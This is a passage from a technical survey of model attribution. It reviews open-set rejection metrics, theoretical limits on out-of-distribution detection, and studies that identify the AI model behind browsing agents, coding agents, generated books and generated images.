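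Neither measure depends on whether the method named the right system. A method that mistook every Birch trace for Cedar could still have a perfect AUROC if it rejected all the outside traces. The open-set classification rate curve accounts for naming by plotting the correct classification rate against the false acceptance rate as the threshold moves. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) defines the correct classification rate as the share of listed cases that the method both accepts and names correctly. The area under the curve summarises the result. It can never exceed the method's closed-set accuracy, because the correct classification rate is highest when the threshold is low enough to accept everything, and there it equals that accuracy.

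A single point on the curve is often easier to interpret than the whole curve. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports both a summary of the curve and the correct classification rate at a 5% false acceptance rate. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a classifier identified types of epileptic seizure from brain recordings with 55% to 74% accuracy when every seizure belonged to a known type. With unknown types mixed in, the better of two rejection methods had an AUROC of 0.64. At a 5% false acceptance rate, the classifier with that method would have accepted and correctly named only 17.5% of the known seizures.

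High closed-set accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result on any of these measures, because closed-set tests contain no outside cases. For example, two methods could both score 100% on a closed-set test but handle outside traces differently. The first gives every outside trace a lower familiarity score than any listed trace, so its AUROC is 1. The second gives outside traces the same distribution of scores as listed ones. Its AUROC is 0.5, its false acceptance rate is 95% when it accepts 95% of listed cases, and the area under its open-set curve is 0.5.

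Real results usually fall between these extremes. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a classifier on 17 image generators and then added images from ten others. Closed-set accuracy was 95.8%, and the area under the open-set curve was 0.875.

### Does a better classifier reject better?

Accuracy doesn't guarantee good rejection, but Vaze and colleagues argued that the two go together in practice. On small standard image tests, they found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and AUROC. On ImageNet, across many kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown categories resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they were very different. They attributed this to more accurate classifiers tending to have better-calibrated confidence, which makes low confidence a better sign that something is unfamiliar. They also found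 that a well-trained ordinary classifier with a threshold on its highest raw score could match or beat more elaborate methods.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested the idea under tighter control by applying 21 rejection methods to 56 versions of one network design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training techniques. Up to the accuracy of the standard version, about 76%, more accurate networks tended to be better at rejecting unknown images, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08. Some techniques that raise accuracy bring the network's features closer together, so known and unknown images overlap more.

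A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so the study shows that accuracy is nearly useless as a guide to rejection among good classifiers of this design, not that it seriously harms rejection. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a stronger link because they often looked at less accurate classifiers or compared different network designs, where a more powerful design may be better at both tasks. The mix of designs could help explain the ImageNet results of Vaze and colleagues, but not their 0.95 correlation on small images, which came from a single lightweight network. Making an already good fingerprinting classifier a few points more accurate may therefore not make it better at rejecting unknown sources.

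*Known By Their Actions* reports a similar problem with agents. One model was the easiest to recognise when it was on the candidate list, but when the researchers left it off, the method did worse than chance at rejecting it on three of four sets of tasks.

No rejection method has proved best everywhere. In *Ranked Activation Shift*, the Mahalanobis method had an average AUROC of 0.87, well above OpenMax and the highest-probability method. In *MahaVar* (2026), which averages results over three other ImageNet networks, the original Mahalanobis method did worse than the highest-probability method. An investigator who chose a method based on one of these studies might have chosen the wrong one for the network under investigation.

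How well a method detects an outside source depends at least as much on the source as on the method. In *Ranked Activation Shift*, OpenMax's AUROC was 0.95 on photographs of plants from the iNaturalist collection, but 0.69 on a set chosen for its similarity to the known categories. A developer could therefore make almost any method look good by testing it on outside sources that are very different from the listed ones.

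Li and colleagues think the problem lies in what a classifier learns, not just in the choice of method. A classifier learns whatever separates the listed classes from one another, which may not include what separates them from everything else. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so the two overlapped in its features, and the Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of just 0.537.

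They also tested how much a perfect distance measure could help. For several ImageNet networks, they trained a detector directly on the features of both known and outside images, which no investigator could do in advance. Even this detector couldn't cleanly separate the harder outside sets from the known images. Using only the most helpful features raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the features that helped with one outside set hurt results on others. So an investigator who tuned the method to reject Alder might make it worse at rejecting another unlisted model.

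This is a strong reason not to assume that a classifier that identifies known sources well will also reject unknown ones well. It is a weaker reason to doubt rejection in general, because the same methods do well when inputs from unknown sources are different enough.

### What no method can guarantee

Better methods may fix some of these failures, but *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that train only on examples from listed sources. It calls the problem learnable if some method's error rate gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable one as the examples accumulate, whatever the outside source is and however common outside cases are. It proves that the problem is not learnable if outside sources can be anything at all.

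Two overlapping distributions are enough to show the main idea of the proof. Suppose Birch's sessions last 0 to 10 minutes and an outside source's last 8 to 18, with every length in each range equally likely. A session under 8 minutes must come from Birch, and one over 10 minutes must come from the outside source. But a fifth of each source's sessions last between 8 and 10 minutes, and for those, session length can't distinguish the two sources.

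Let α be the share of cases that come from the outside source. If α is below one half, calling the doubtful sessions Birch gives the lowest error rate, 0.2α. If α is above one half, rejecting them is better, with an error rate of 0.2(1 − α). The lowest achievable error therefore rises linearly from 0 to 10% as α goes from 0 to one half, then falls linearly back to 0 at α = 1.

A method trained only on Birch has no data that reveals α, so it must use one fixed rule for the doubtful sessions. The error rate of any fixed rule is (1 − α) × (its error on Birch) + α × (its error on the outside source), which is a straight line in α. Calling the doubtful sessions Birch matches the best achievable error until α reaches one half, but its error then keeps rising to 20% while the best achievable error falls to 0. Rejecting them all fails in the same way at the other end. Rejecting half of them gives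 a constant 10% error, which is optimal only when α is exactly one half. No fixed rule is optimal for every α, and collecting another million Birch sessions wouldn't change that.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the problem can remain even if the sources never overlap. Any finite collection of Birch examples has gaps between them. A new trace that lands in a gap could be a Birch trace that nobody had recorded yet, or it could come from an outside source whose traces fall only in the gaps, and the examples are consistent with both. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extended their own impossibility results to AUROC, so switching to a measure that doesn't depend on α doesn't avoid the problem.

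Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection becomes learnable under extra assumptions. One is that every outside trace lies more than some known distance from everything the listed sources can produce. A method can then accept a trace only if it lies within that distance of an example already collected, so it never accepts an outside trace. At first it will reject many genuine Birch traces, but it will reject fewer as the collection grows. Detection is also learnable if the sources don't overlap and probability changes smoothly from trace to trace, either for the listed sources or for the outside ones. This prevents one source's traces from occupying tiny gaps between another's.

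An investigator may be able to reasonably rely on a minimum distance when the possible culprits are models from unrelated developers. This is hard to defend when the culprit could be a private fine-tune of Birch, because fine-tuning can change a model's weights by an arbitrarily small amount, and its behaviour may hardly change.

The theorems show that whether rejection works depends on what the outside sources are like, which can't be learned from the listed examples. They don't imply that rejection usually fails. A measured false acceptance rate is evidence about outside sources similar to those in the test, so anyone quoting one should also say which systems the testers left off the list.

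### Two meanings of "open-set"

In work on fingerprinting, "open-set" may refer to either of two separate abilities: rejecting unknown systems, or letting users enrol new ones without retraining the method. With a nearest-template classifier like the one in *Say Shibboleth*, users should be able to enrol a model by collecting some of its text and making one more template. But if an Alder trace arrives on Monday and the investigator adds Alder's template on Tuesday, the classifier will already have attributed the trace to Birch or another listed model.

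OpenMax can reject Alder from the start, but enrolling Alder requires adding an output to the underlying network and training the network to use it.

Livne and colleagues' image classifier can both add new generators and reject images from unlisted ones, and they tested the two abilities separately. They added the ten extra generators by refitting only the network's last layer, which took about two minutes. The updated classifier identified images from the new generators with 85.1% accuracy, while accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. To reject images, they used the gap between the classifier's best match and the rest. This worked least well on fine-tunes of listed generators, whose images the classifier confidently attributed to a related generator on the list.

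Ideally, a method that rejects every known candidate would then add the new source to the list of candidates. *Known By Their Actions* suggests that a website could do this by collecting examples from the new model when it sees an unfamiliar trace. This works only if the website can find out which model produced the trace and get access to it.

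## How well do an agent's actions identify the model behind it?

A website can collect examples from a new model only if it first notices that the model is new. *Known By Their Actions* tested classifiers on browsing agents' actions and found them fairly good at identifying models on a list of known candidates, but poor at noticing when a model was not on the list.

### Naming a model from its clicks

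Lugoloobi and colleagues ran 14 models in one harness, MidScene.js, which operates an ordinary web browser. Five were commercial, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. The other nine were open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves. The agents used Wikipedia to answer two sets of questions (2WikiMultiHopQA and FRAMES) and worked on two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon (WebShop and DeepShop).

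A script in each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes, with their times. The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as the average pause between clicks, how far down the agent scrolled, and the share of clicks that landed on links. They trained five kinds of classifier on these numbers. The best was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

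The study measures success with F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a classifier attributes 40 sessions to a model called Birch and is right about 36 of them. Its precision for Birch is 36/40, or 90%. If Birch produced 45 sessions in all, the classifier's recall is 36/45, or 80%. F1 is then 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 85%. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of all the models' F1 scores.

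The study's headline F1 of 96% is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the two sets of Wikipedia questions. Across all 14 models, XGBoost's macro-F1 ranged from 73% to 79% depending on the environment, far better than the roughly 7% expected from guessing. F1 varied widely between models. It was 66% to 75% for Claude Opus 4.6, and only 45% for GLM-4.6V-Flash on WebShop.

These differences don't seem to reflect how capable the models are. On FRAMES, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly and had an F1 of 69%, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered 3% correctly and had an F1 of 90%. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and F1 was only 0.14.

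Macro-F1 fell as the candidate list grew, from about 0.97 with two candidates to 0.78 with all 14 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and from about 0.96 to 0.74 on WebShop. The study didn't test more than 14 candidates, but an investigator with a hundred would probably get an even lower score.

The classifier also needs a fairly long session. The average macro-F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 it reached on complete sessions. So an agent that opens a page, fills in one form and leaves may not provide enough evidence to identify its model.

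When the researchers grouped the 14 models into ten families and scored just the family, the average score rose by only one to three percentage points, so most errors confused models from different families. But the study defines families narrowly, treating Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 as separate families and doing the same with the two Gemini 3 models. An investigator who only needed to name the developer might therefore do better.

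### When the model is not on the list

The researchers tested whether the classifier could detect a model outside the candidate list. They left out one model at a time, trained the classifier on the other 13, and checked whether the missing model's sessions scored as less familiar than sessions from the listed models. Most AUROC values were above about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Detection worked much better for GPT-5.4 in one environment, with an AUROC of 0.84. For Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was listed, the AUROC was worse than chance in three of the four environments, at 0.38 to 0.47.

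An AUROC below 0.5 means that the unlisted model tends to look more familiar than the listed ones. At 0.38, a random Seed session looks more familiar than a random session from a listed model 62% of the time. A rule that rejects the least familiar sessions would therefore reject listed models more readily than Seed. Reversing the rule would work for Seed but fail for most of the other models, and an investigator facing an unknown source can't tell which case applies.

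Even the more typical AUROC of 0.60 is too low to be of much use. Suppose familiarity scores follow bell curves with the same spread for listed and unlisted models, and the investigator sets the threshold to accept 95% of listed sessions. At an AUROC of 0.60, that threshold would also accept about 90% of sessions from the unlisted model. It would accept about 59% at an AUROC of 0.84 and 98% at 0.38. The real curves may have other shapes, but a threshold strict enough to reject most sessions from unlisted models would probably also reject a large share of listed sessions.

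Lugoloobi and colleagues claim that their study supports open-set detection, but acknowledge that the support is weak. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that unlisted models usually leave some sign that they are unfamiliar, but that this sign is rarely strong enough to rely on for a single session.

### Why the easiest model to name was hard to reject

One explanation for the Seed result is the problem that Li and colleagues found in image classifiers, which learn to separate the listed classes from one another but not necessarily from anything else. Decision trees can have this problem when an unlisted model's behavior is more extreme than that of the listed models. Suppose that Seed pauses for 12 seconds between clicks, Cedar for about 7, and every other model for less than 5. With Seed on the list, the trees can separate it from Cedar with a cut-off of around 10 seconds.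 Without Seed, they only have to separate Cedar from the faster models, so they put their cut-offs at around 6 seconds and attribute everything slower to Cedar. Seed's sessions are well past every cut-off, while some of Cedar's own fall close to them. A familiarity measure based on the classifier's confidence will therefore rate Seed's sessions as more typical of Cedar than some of Cedar's own.

These pauses are invented, but the study found that its classifiers relied more on the timing of an agent's actions than on which actions it took. The same reasoning could explain GPT-5.4's better result. A model whose behaviour falls between those of several listed models, rather than beyond them, would split the trees' votes and so look unfamiliar.

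The study's other results offer some evidence for this explanation. A classifier trained on Seed's sessions identified Seed with an F1 of 96%, so the 41 measurements must contain enough information to separate it from the listed models. The problem is that a classifier trained without Seed hasn't learned which information to use.

A rival explanation is that the classifier mistook Seed for a close relative. That was a good explanation for fine-tunes of image generators, but it fits less well here. Seed and GPT-5.4 are each the only listed member of their families, yet they had opposite results. (UI-TARS-1.5-7B also comes from ByteDance, so Seed may not be entirely without relatives.)

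This explanation is plausible but unproven. A more direct test would be to repeat the experiment using distance from the known sessions instead of the classifier's confidence. If Seed's AUROC then rose well above 0.5, the original measure of familiarity would be the likely cause of the earlier result.

### Changing the harness or the task

The scores for listed models come from test sessions that used the same harness and kind of task as the training sessions. Lugoloobi and colleagues also changed these conditions one at a time.

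| Sessions used for training | Sessions used for testing | Models | Macro-F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task and harness | Same task and harness | 14 | 73–79% | 7% |
| Other task on the same website | New task | 14 | 41–56% | 7% |
| Both tasks on the website | Either task | 14 | 71–81% | 7% |
| Other website | New website | 14 | 26–30% | 7% |
| Other harness | New harness | 6 | 10–21% | 17% |
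| Both harnesses | Either harness or a mixture | 6 | 74–81% | 17% |

Changing the harness reduced the classifiers' performance the most. The researchers ran six of the models in a second harness, Browser Use. Classifiers trained and tested within Browser Use did about as well as those trained and tested within MidScene.js, but classifiers trained in one harness and tested in the other did little or no better than guessing. The harness determines which actions the model can take and how the interaction proceeds, so the same model leaves different traces in each.

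Training on sessions from both harnesses raised macro-F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. This makes the method practical for a website whose visitors use a few popular harnesses, because its owner can collect examples from each. Such training doesn't help when the harness is missing from the reference set, so an operator who writes a private harness can make a well-known model as hard to recognise as an unlisted one.

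Changing the task lowered scores less on average, but one model's score fell sharply. Qwen3.5-27B had an F1 of 97% when the researchers trained and tested XGBoost on FRAMES, but below 1% when they tested the same kind of classifier on the other Wikipedia questions. A high score on one task therefore doesn't show that a model has a style an investigator could recognise elsewhere.

An incident will often combine these changes. The investigator may have traces from an unfamiliar task on a website where nobody has collected examples. If the harness is also unknown, this kind of classifier provides almost no evidence about the model.

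### Delays and other disguises

Because timing is so useful for identifying a model, an operator might try to hide one by adding random pauses between its actions. Adding such pauses sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions. Retraining the classifier on delayed sessions restored most of the lost accuracy, and it then relied more on other features, such as how widely the clicks were spread and how many landed on links.

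Giving every model the same browsing instructions had a similar effect. In a test with four models on WebShop, macro-F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44 when the models were told to search once, inspect the results in order and avoid revisiting pages. Retraining the classifier on sessions with these instructions raised macro-F1 to 0.96.

The disguises are therefore weak against an investigator who knows about them and can collect matching examples. That is hard to do after an incident, because the investigator usually doesn't have the operator's instructions. The investigator could add artificial pauses to existing recordings, but would have to run the candidate models again to imitate new instructions.

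Unintended differences in timing might also affect identification. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open-weight models with two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Classifiers trained on data from one program and tested on data from the other had a macro-F1 of 0.83 to 0.84, so the choice of program mattered far less than the choice of harness. The researchers didn't vary the processors or server locations, either of which could change the pauses.

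### Shell commands and coding tasks

Pasquini and colleagues report higher accuracy using a different kind of action, the shell commands a hacking agent runs on a decoy server. Their method, Trace, identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions. The test was closed-set, with seven models in a single scenario resembling a hacking competition, so it doesn't show how Trace would handle a model outside those seven.

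Trace's test included only one model from each of its seven families, so a classifier that had learned only patterns specific to Alder's June version would score as well as one that had learned what all Alder models have in common. The 98% result is good evidence that commands can separate seven particular models under matching conditions, but weaker evidence that Trace can recognise a family from a version it wasn't trained on.

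In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested sources outside the known candidates. Their method, LIDAR, identifies the model inside a coding agent by giving the agent small programming tasks. An earlier version of the study covered 36 models in two harnesses, and the current one covers 24 models in three: OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent.

LIDAR uses three pairs of jobs. The first pair tests whether the agent checks its work after fixing a bug. In the second, the first run of the tests may fail with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the agent just retries or looks for a cause. In the third, a test may contradict the written instructions, and the agent must choose which to follow. Models can produce the same correct fix in different ways. In one set of examples, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file first, and MiniMax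 M3 looked for related tests and ran them.

LIDAR calculates 272 measurements from the six jobs and uses a form of Mahalanobis distance to compare them with examples from each listed model. When all 24 models were on the list, it identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness.

For the open-set test, Wang and colleagues listed 16 models as known candidates. They trained a separate detector to distinguish these from four unlisted models, then tested it on four more unlisted models that it had not been trained on. Each of these test models came from a family with two members already on the list, so the test reasonably approximates a new release from a known developer.

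LIDAR falsely accepted 12% to 15% of the samples from these outside models. It accepted and correctly named 71% to 76% of the samples from listed models. When the data was divided differently between training the detector and setting its threshold, false acceptances fell to 2.5%, but correct acceptances also fell, to 59%. LLMmap, an older method that identifies models from their answers to set questions, falsely accepted 90% to 100% of the outside samples. The comparison somewhat favours LIDAR, because LLMmap's detector was developed without any examples of outside models.

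These results are much better than those for browsing agents, and they fit the idea that a method needs to learn to reject outside models separately from learning to name known ones. They don't prove it, because LIDAR also had better evidence, with six controlled jobs for each sample and a known harness. Four outside models are also too few to show how LIDAR would handle a private fine-tune or a model from an unlisted family.

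The bigger obstacle for an investigator is that using LIDAR requires choosing the agent's tasks. It is meant to check whether an online service is running the model it advertises, and the person checking controls the harness. Wang and colleagues also fitted separate references for each harness. They didn't test unknown harnesses, or agents that switch between models during a task, as some agents in the first section do.

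*AgentTrace* (2026) requires the same access. It has an agent copy ambiguous strings of characters into a tool and identifies the model from how the agent repairs the resulting errors. It is also closed-set by definition.

Ordinary coding logs may still help identify the model. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared ten coding agents and identified them from their traces nearly 90% of the time, against 11% for guessing. It also found that distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of other models, behave more like one another than their test scores would suggest. If the true source is a distilled model missing from the candidate list, its behavior may therefore point to a relative on the list. The study also found that the same model behaves quite differently in different harnesses, as the browsing-agent results showed.

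### Recognising a product is a different task

Some of the highest reported accuracies are for identifying agent products, meaning a harness plus the model and instructions it comes with. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each completed 1,000 trials on a purpose-built website, where it booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the products from one another and from 56 human volunteers.

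Many of these differences probably come from the harness, the software that carries out the model's decisions. For example, some products paste text into a form while others type it key by key, and some click a button without first moving the mouse across the page. A model may decide to enter "London" in a box, but the harness usually determines whether the word is pasted or typed. If a developer replaced the model and kept the harness, much of the fingerprint could remain the same.

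The study's labels also don't separate the model from the rest of the product. A classifier trained to output "Comet" can use anything that distinguishes Comet from the other six products, whether it comes from the model, the harness or the browser. Showing that the classifier had identified the model would have required testing several models in the same product, or the same model in several products.

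*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARK, a system that identified six agent frameworks with 100% accuracy and also distinguished them from people and traditional web crawlers. Three of the six (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) were running the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the model can't explain how MARK told those three apart.

MARK combines mouse and keyboard behaviour with details of how the agent's software connects to the website. For example, AutoGen gave inconsistent descriptions of its browser, and Browser Use broke the normal rules for certain request headers. These connection details can help identify the harness before the agent has clicked on anything. But an investigator who used them to name GPT-5.4-mini as the model would be assuming that the operator had chosen it.

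Code that agents submit to public projects can also identify the agent without identifying the model behind it. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) used 33,580 proposed code changes to distinguish OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, with an F1 of 97.2%. Cursor and Copilot let users choose among models from several companies, so a correct match to either agent doesn't show which model it was using.

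Recognising the product can still be a useful first step. MARK and *FP-Agent* each treat Browser Use as a single category, while *Known By Their Actions* distinguished six models running inside it with a macro-F1 of about 0.80. An investigator could therefore identify Browser Use first and then compare the session with examples of different models running inside it. That comparison would still be unreliable if the true model were not among the examples.

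## How well does a text or an image identify the model that made it?

Much of a browsing agent's fingerprint came from its harness. A finished text or image depends more directly on the model, so it should be better evidence of which model made it. This holds for unaltered samples from known candidates, where the best classifiers identify the source of a book or picture at least 95% of the time. Identification is less reliable when the model is not among the candidates, or when the sample has undergone ordinary handling such as editing or reposting.

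### Books by known and unknown authors

Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had ten models write 325 English books, averaging 49,000 words, and tested whether attribution methods could identify which model wrote each book. They then left one model at a time out of the training data and tested the methods on its books. The scores of strong methods fell by up to 70%, or by up to 90% with only three to five training books per model.

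They also introduced a fingerprint called TRACE, which is unrelated to the similarly named method for shell commands. It measures how predictable each word is to a small language model such as GPT-2. Suppose the small model ranks the first word of a sentence as the 3rd most likely, the next word as the 40th and the one after that as the 1st. TRACE records the pairs (3, 40) and (40, 1), and counts such pairs over the whole book to map which ranks tend to follow which. It then attributes a new book to the model with the most similar map. Other versions use the small model's uncertainty at each word instead of the rank.

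*MULTIGHOSTBENCH* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 928 books averaging about 59,000 words, in English, German, Italian, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Five models wrote the books: Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the "OOD-Author" (out-of-distribution) test, the researchers again held out one model at a time.

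For each method, the researchers chose the confidence threshold that best balanced naming an author against rejecting the book, using a development set of only ten books per language. They kept that threshold fixed for every test because an investigator wouldn't know whether the author was on the list. Rejecting a book counts as correct only if its author was held out of the list. A method that rejected every book would get all the known authors wrong and all the unknown ones right, so neither score means much alone.

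With 10 to 30 training books per model, a classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual neural network, did much better with known authors than with unknown ones. Its macro-F1 fell from 1.00 with known authors to 0.33 with unknown ones in English, from 0.96 to 0.20 in Italian and from 1.00 to 0.44 in Spanish, but only from 0.95 to 0.66 in German. In English and Italian, the classifier was worse at rejecting unknown authors than when it had at most five training books per model. Greco and colleagues suggest that the extra data may have made it overconfident.

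A much older method did better. It counts short sequences of characters and words, known as n-grams, and learns which ones each author favours. These are its macro-F1 scores with the larger amount of training data:

| Language | Threshold | Known authors, no threshold | Known authors, with threshold | Unknown authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.757 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| German | 0.937 | 1.000 | 0.803 | 1.000 |
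| Italian | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Spanish | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.869 | 0.992 |
| Russian | 0.658 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.733 |
| Chinese | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.946 |

Without a threshold, the n-gram method correctly identified the author of every book by a known author. With the threshold, it rejected some of these books, mostly in German, Italian and Spanish. The threshold was strictest in those languages, and the method rejected unknown authors almost perfectly there. In Russian, which had the loosest threshold, the method rejected no books by known authors but did worst with unknown ones. The differences between languages may therefore come less from the languages themselves than from where the threshold happened to fall when it was set on ten development books.

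Scores with one to five training books per model were erratic. One version of TRACE scored 0.92 on known authors and 0.03 on unknown ones in German, but 0.41 and 0.89 in Russian. Each language had only 52 to 61 test books, so even the good results need confirmation on a larger sample.

### Short and edited texts

The XLM-RoBERTa classifier can read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so Greco and colleagues split each book into passages and averaged the predictions. Few incidents leave as much text as a book. An average book makes about 170 passages, whereas a blog post might make two or three and an abusive message less than one.

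Combining weak evidence from many passages can give a near-certain answer. Suppose there are only two possible authors, and a classifier picks the right one from a single passage 60% of the time. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 170 passages would be right more than 99% of the time. Passages from one book are not really independent, so the true gain is probably smaller. Even so, a perfect score on books is weak evidence that the same classifier would do well on a few lines.

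News articles are closer to the length of text an investigator might have. *OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) used seven open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, to write English articles from HuffPost headlines. La Cava and Tagarelli describe the texts as usually longer than 1,000 tokens, while Shetty and colleagues list the average as under 500 words. Classifiers had to attribute each article to one of the seven models or to a human, and the best reached an F1 of 0.997.

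This score depended heavily on the model having written the entire article. The best F1 fell to 0.871 when each model rewrote its own article and to 0.510 when the models wrote essays instead of news. It was only 0.286 when a model revised a person's article, and 0.148 when a model continued one. Guessing among eight possible authors would be right about one time in eight, so the classifiers did little better than chance in this last case.

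Those mixed texts are probably the most relevant to real incidents, since people often use a model to polish or extend something they wrote. The benchmark has no task in which a person edits a model's draft to disguise it.

La Cava and Tagarelli also tested texts from Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, a model absent from training, but scored only whether each method called them human or machine. A method that attributed all these texts to Llama would have got full marks, so the test doesn't measure whether a method can answer "none of these". Greco and colleagues list two benchmarks whose texts are still shorter, averaging under 200 words. These are TuringBench and MultiSocial, and neither tests methods on a model left out of training.

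### When the language changes

Greco and colleagues also trained classifiers on the five models' books in one language and tested them on the same models' books in another. After training on Italian, the XLM-RoBERTa classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.98 on Spanish and 0.81 on Chinese. After training on English, its macro-F1 on Chinese was only 0.33.

The n-gram method, again trained on the larger set of Italian books, scored zero in all five other languages. Without the confidence threshold, which the researchers had set on Italian books, it scored 0.96 on English and Spanish and 0.90 on Russian, though only 0.18 on Chinese. The method could often identify which model had written an English or Spanish book, but its confidence was below the threshold. The researchers conclude that such methods pick up patterns largely specific to one language, but the scores without the threshold suggest otherwise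 for this method.

An investigator who received "none of these" for one of those books might start looking for an unlisted model even though the book's author was on the list. Rejection shows only that a sample looks unfamiliar, and an unlisted source is one of several possible reasons for that.

These tests don't cover translated text, because the models wrote each book directly in its language. A translation replaces most of the author's wording, and if a language model translated the text, a classifier might identify that model instead of the one that wrote the original.

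### Twenty-seven image generators

Identifying the source of an image takes much less evidence. The classifier built by Livne and colleagues cuts an image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, scores each square separately and averages the scores. In a test with 25 generators, it identified the right one 92% of the time from a single square, or 0.4% of a typical image, and 98% of the time from sixteen squares.

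Livne and colleagues ran the rejection test on OpenFake, a collection of images made by many people with varied prompts and settings. They ran it five times, each time choosing 17 generators at random to list and leaving ten unlisted. The AUROC averaged 0.896, and the open-set curve area was 0.875.

These are good scores, but they hide large differences between generators. The researchers set the threshold to accept 95% of images from listed generators, then measured how often the classifier rejected images from each unlisted one:

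| Family | Share of images rejected when the generator was not listed |
|---|---|
| Imagen | Imagen 4: 99%; Imagen 3: 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | SD 3.5: 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | DreamShaper: 88%; SD 1.5: 82%; SD 2.1: 67% |
| Ideogram | Ideogram 3: 88% |
| GPT | GPT Image 1: 77% |
| Flux | Flux 1.1 Pro: 84%; Flux Realism: 55%; HiDream: 55%; Flux Amateur: 52%; Mystic: 52%; Flux.1 Dev: 49%; Chroma: 49%; Flux.1 Schnell: 46% |
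| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | SDXL: 41%; RealVis: 37%; EpicRealism: 26%; Juggernaut: 18%; ToR: 8% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney 7: 69%; Midjourney 6: 3% |
| xAI | Grok 2: 13% |
| DALL·E | DALL·E 3: 3% |

The average rate, weighted by the number of draws in which each generator was unlisted, is 52%. So the classifier falsely accepted about 48% of the images from unlisted generators, despite an AUROC close to 0.9. Some individual rates are less reliable because eight of the 25 generators, including Midjourney 6, were unlisted in only one draw.

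The SDXL fine-tunes were among the hardest to reject, because they share most of their fingerprint with listed relatives. Midjourney 6 also had a listed relative, Midjourney 7. But family resemblance can't easily explain why the classifier assigned most DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 images to a listed generator with high confidence, since each of those models was the only member of its family in the collection.

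The problem with DALL·E 3 may lie partly in the confidence score, as it may have for Seed-2.0-Lite among the browsing agents. In one draw, the researchers used the network's internal features to group images from the ten unlisted generators, without giving the grouping program the images' sources. DALL·E 3's images formed a clean group of their own. The features therefore capture something distinctive about them, although this test compared them only with images from other unlisted generators, not with images from the listed ones that the classifier mistook them for.

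Across the five draws, an average of 93% of the images in a group came from the same generator, though images from closely related generators were often grouped together. An investigator with several suspicious images might therefore be able to show that they probably share a source, or at least a family of generators, even if the investigator couldn't name it.

The classifier also has no category for real photographs. When the researchers gave it a photograph and a plain grey rectangle, it had to attribute both to a generator. An investigator therefore needs separate evidence that an image is AI-generated before asking which model made it. The researchers also did not vary settings such as the number of generation steps, so it is unclear how much of each fingerprint comes from the model and how much from those settings.

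### Finding the family first

*DNA* identifies an image generator's family and its exact model separately, using two different parts of the generator. Many generators work on a compressed code instead of pixels, and a component called an autoencoder converts between the two. Models in a family usually share an autoencoder, so it can identify the family but not the exact model.

The family step passes the image through each listed family's autoencoder twice. An image produced by that autoencoder changes by about the same small amount both times. Other images change a lot on the first pass, which pulls them towards what the autoencoder normally produces, and much less on the second. For example, changes of 12 and 10 give a ratio of 1.2, which suggests a match, while changes of 40 and 10 give a ratio of 4, which suggests a different source. The method also adjusts the ratio for how smooth the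 image is. An image goes on to the next step only if exactly one family's test accepts it.

The second step adds random noise to the image's compressed code and compares how well each listed model in the family handles the result. Many generators do this by predicting the noise, as they were trained to do. The true source tends to make the smallest errors.

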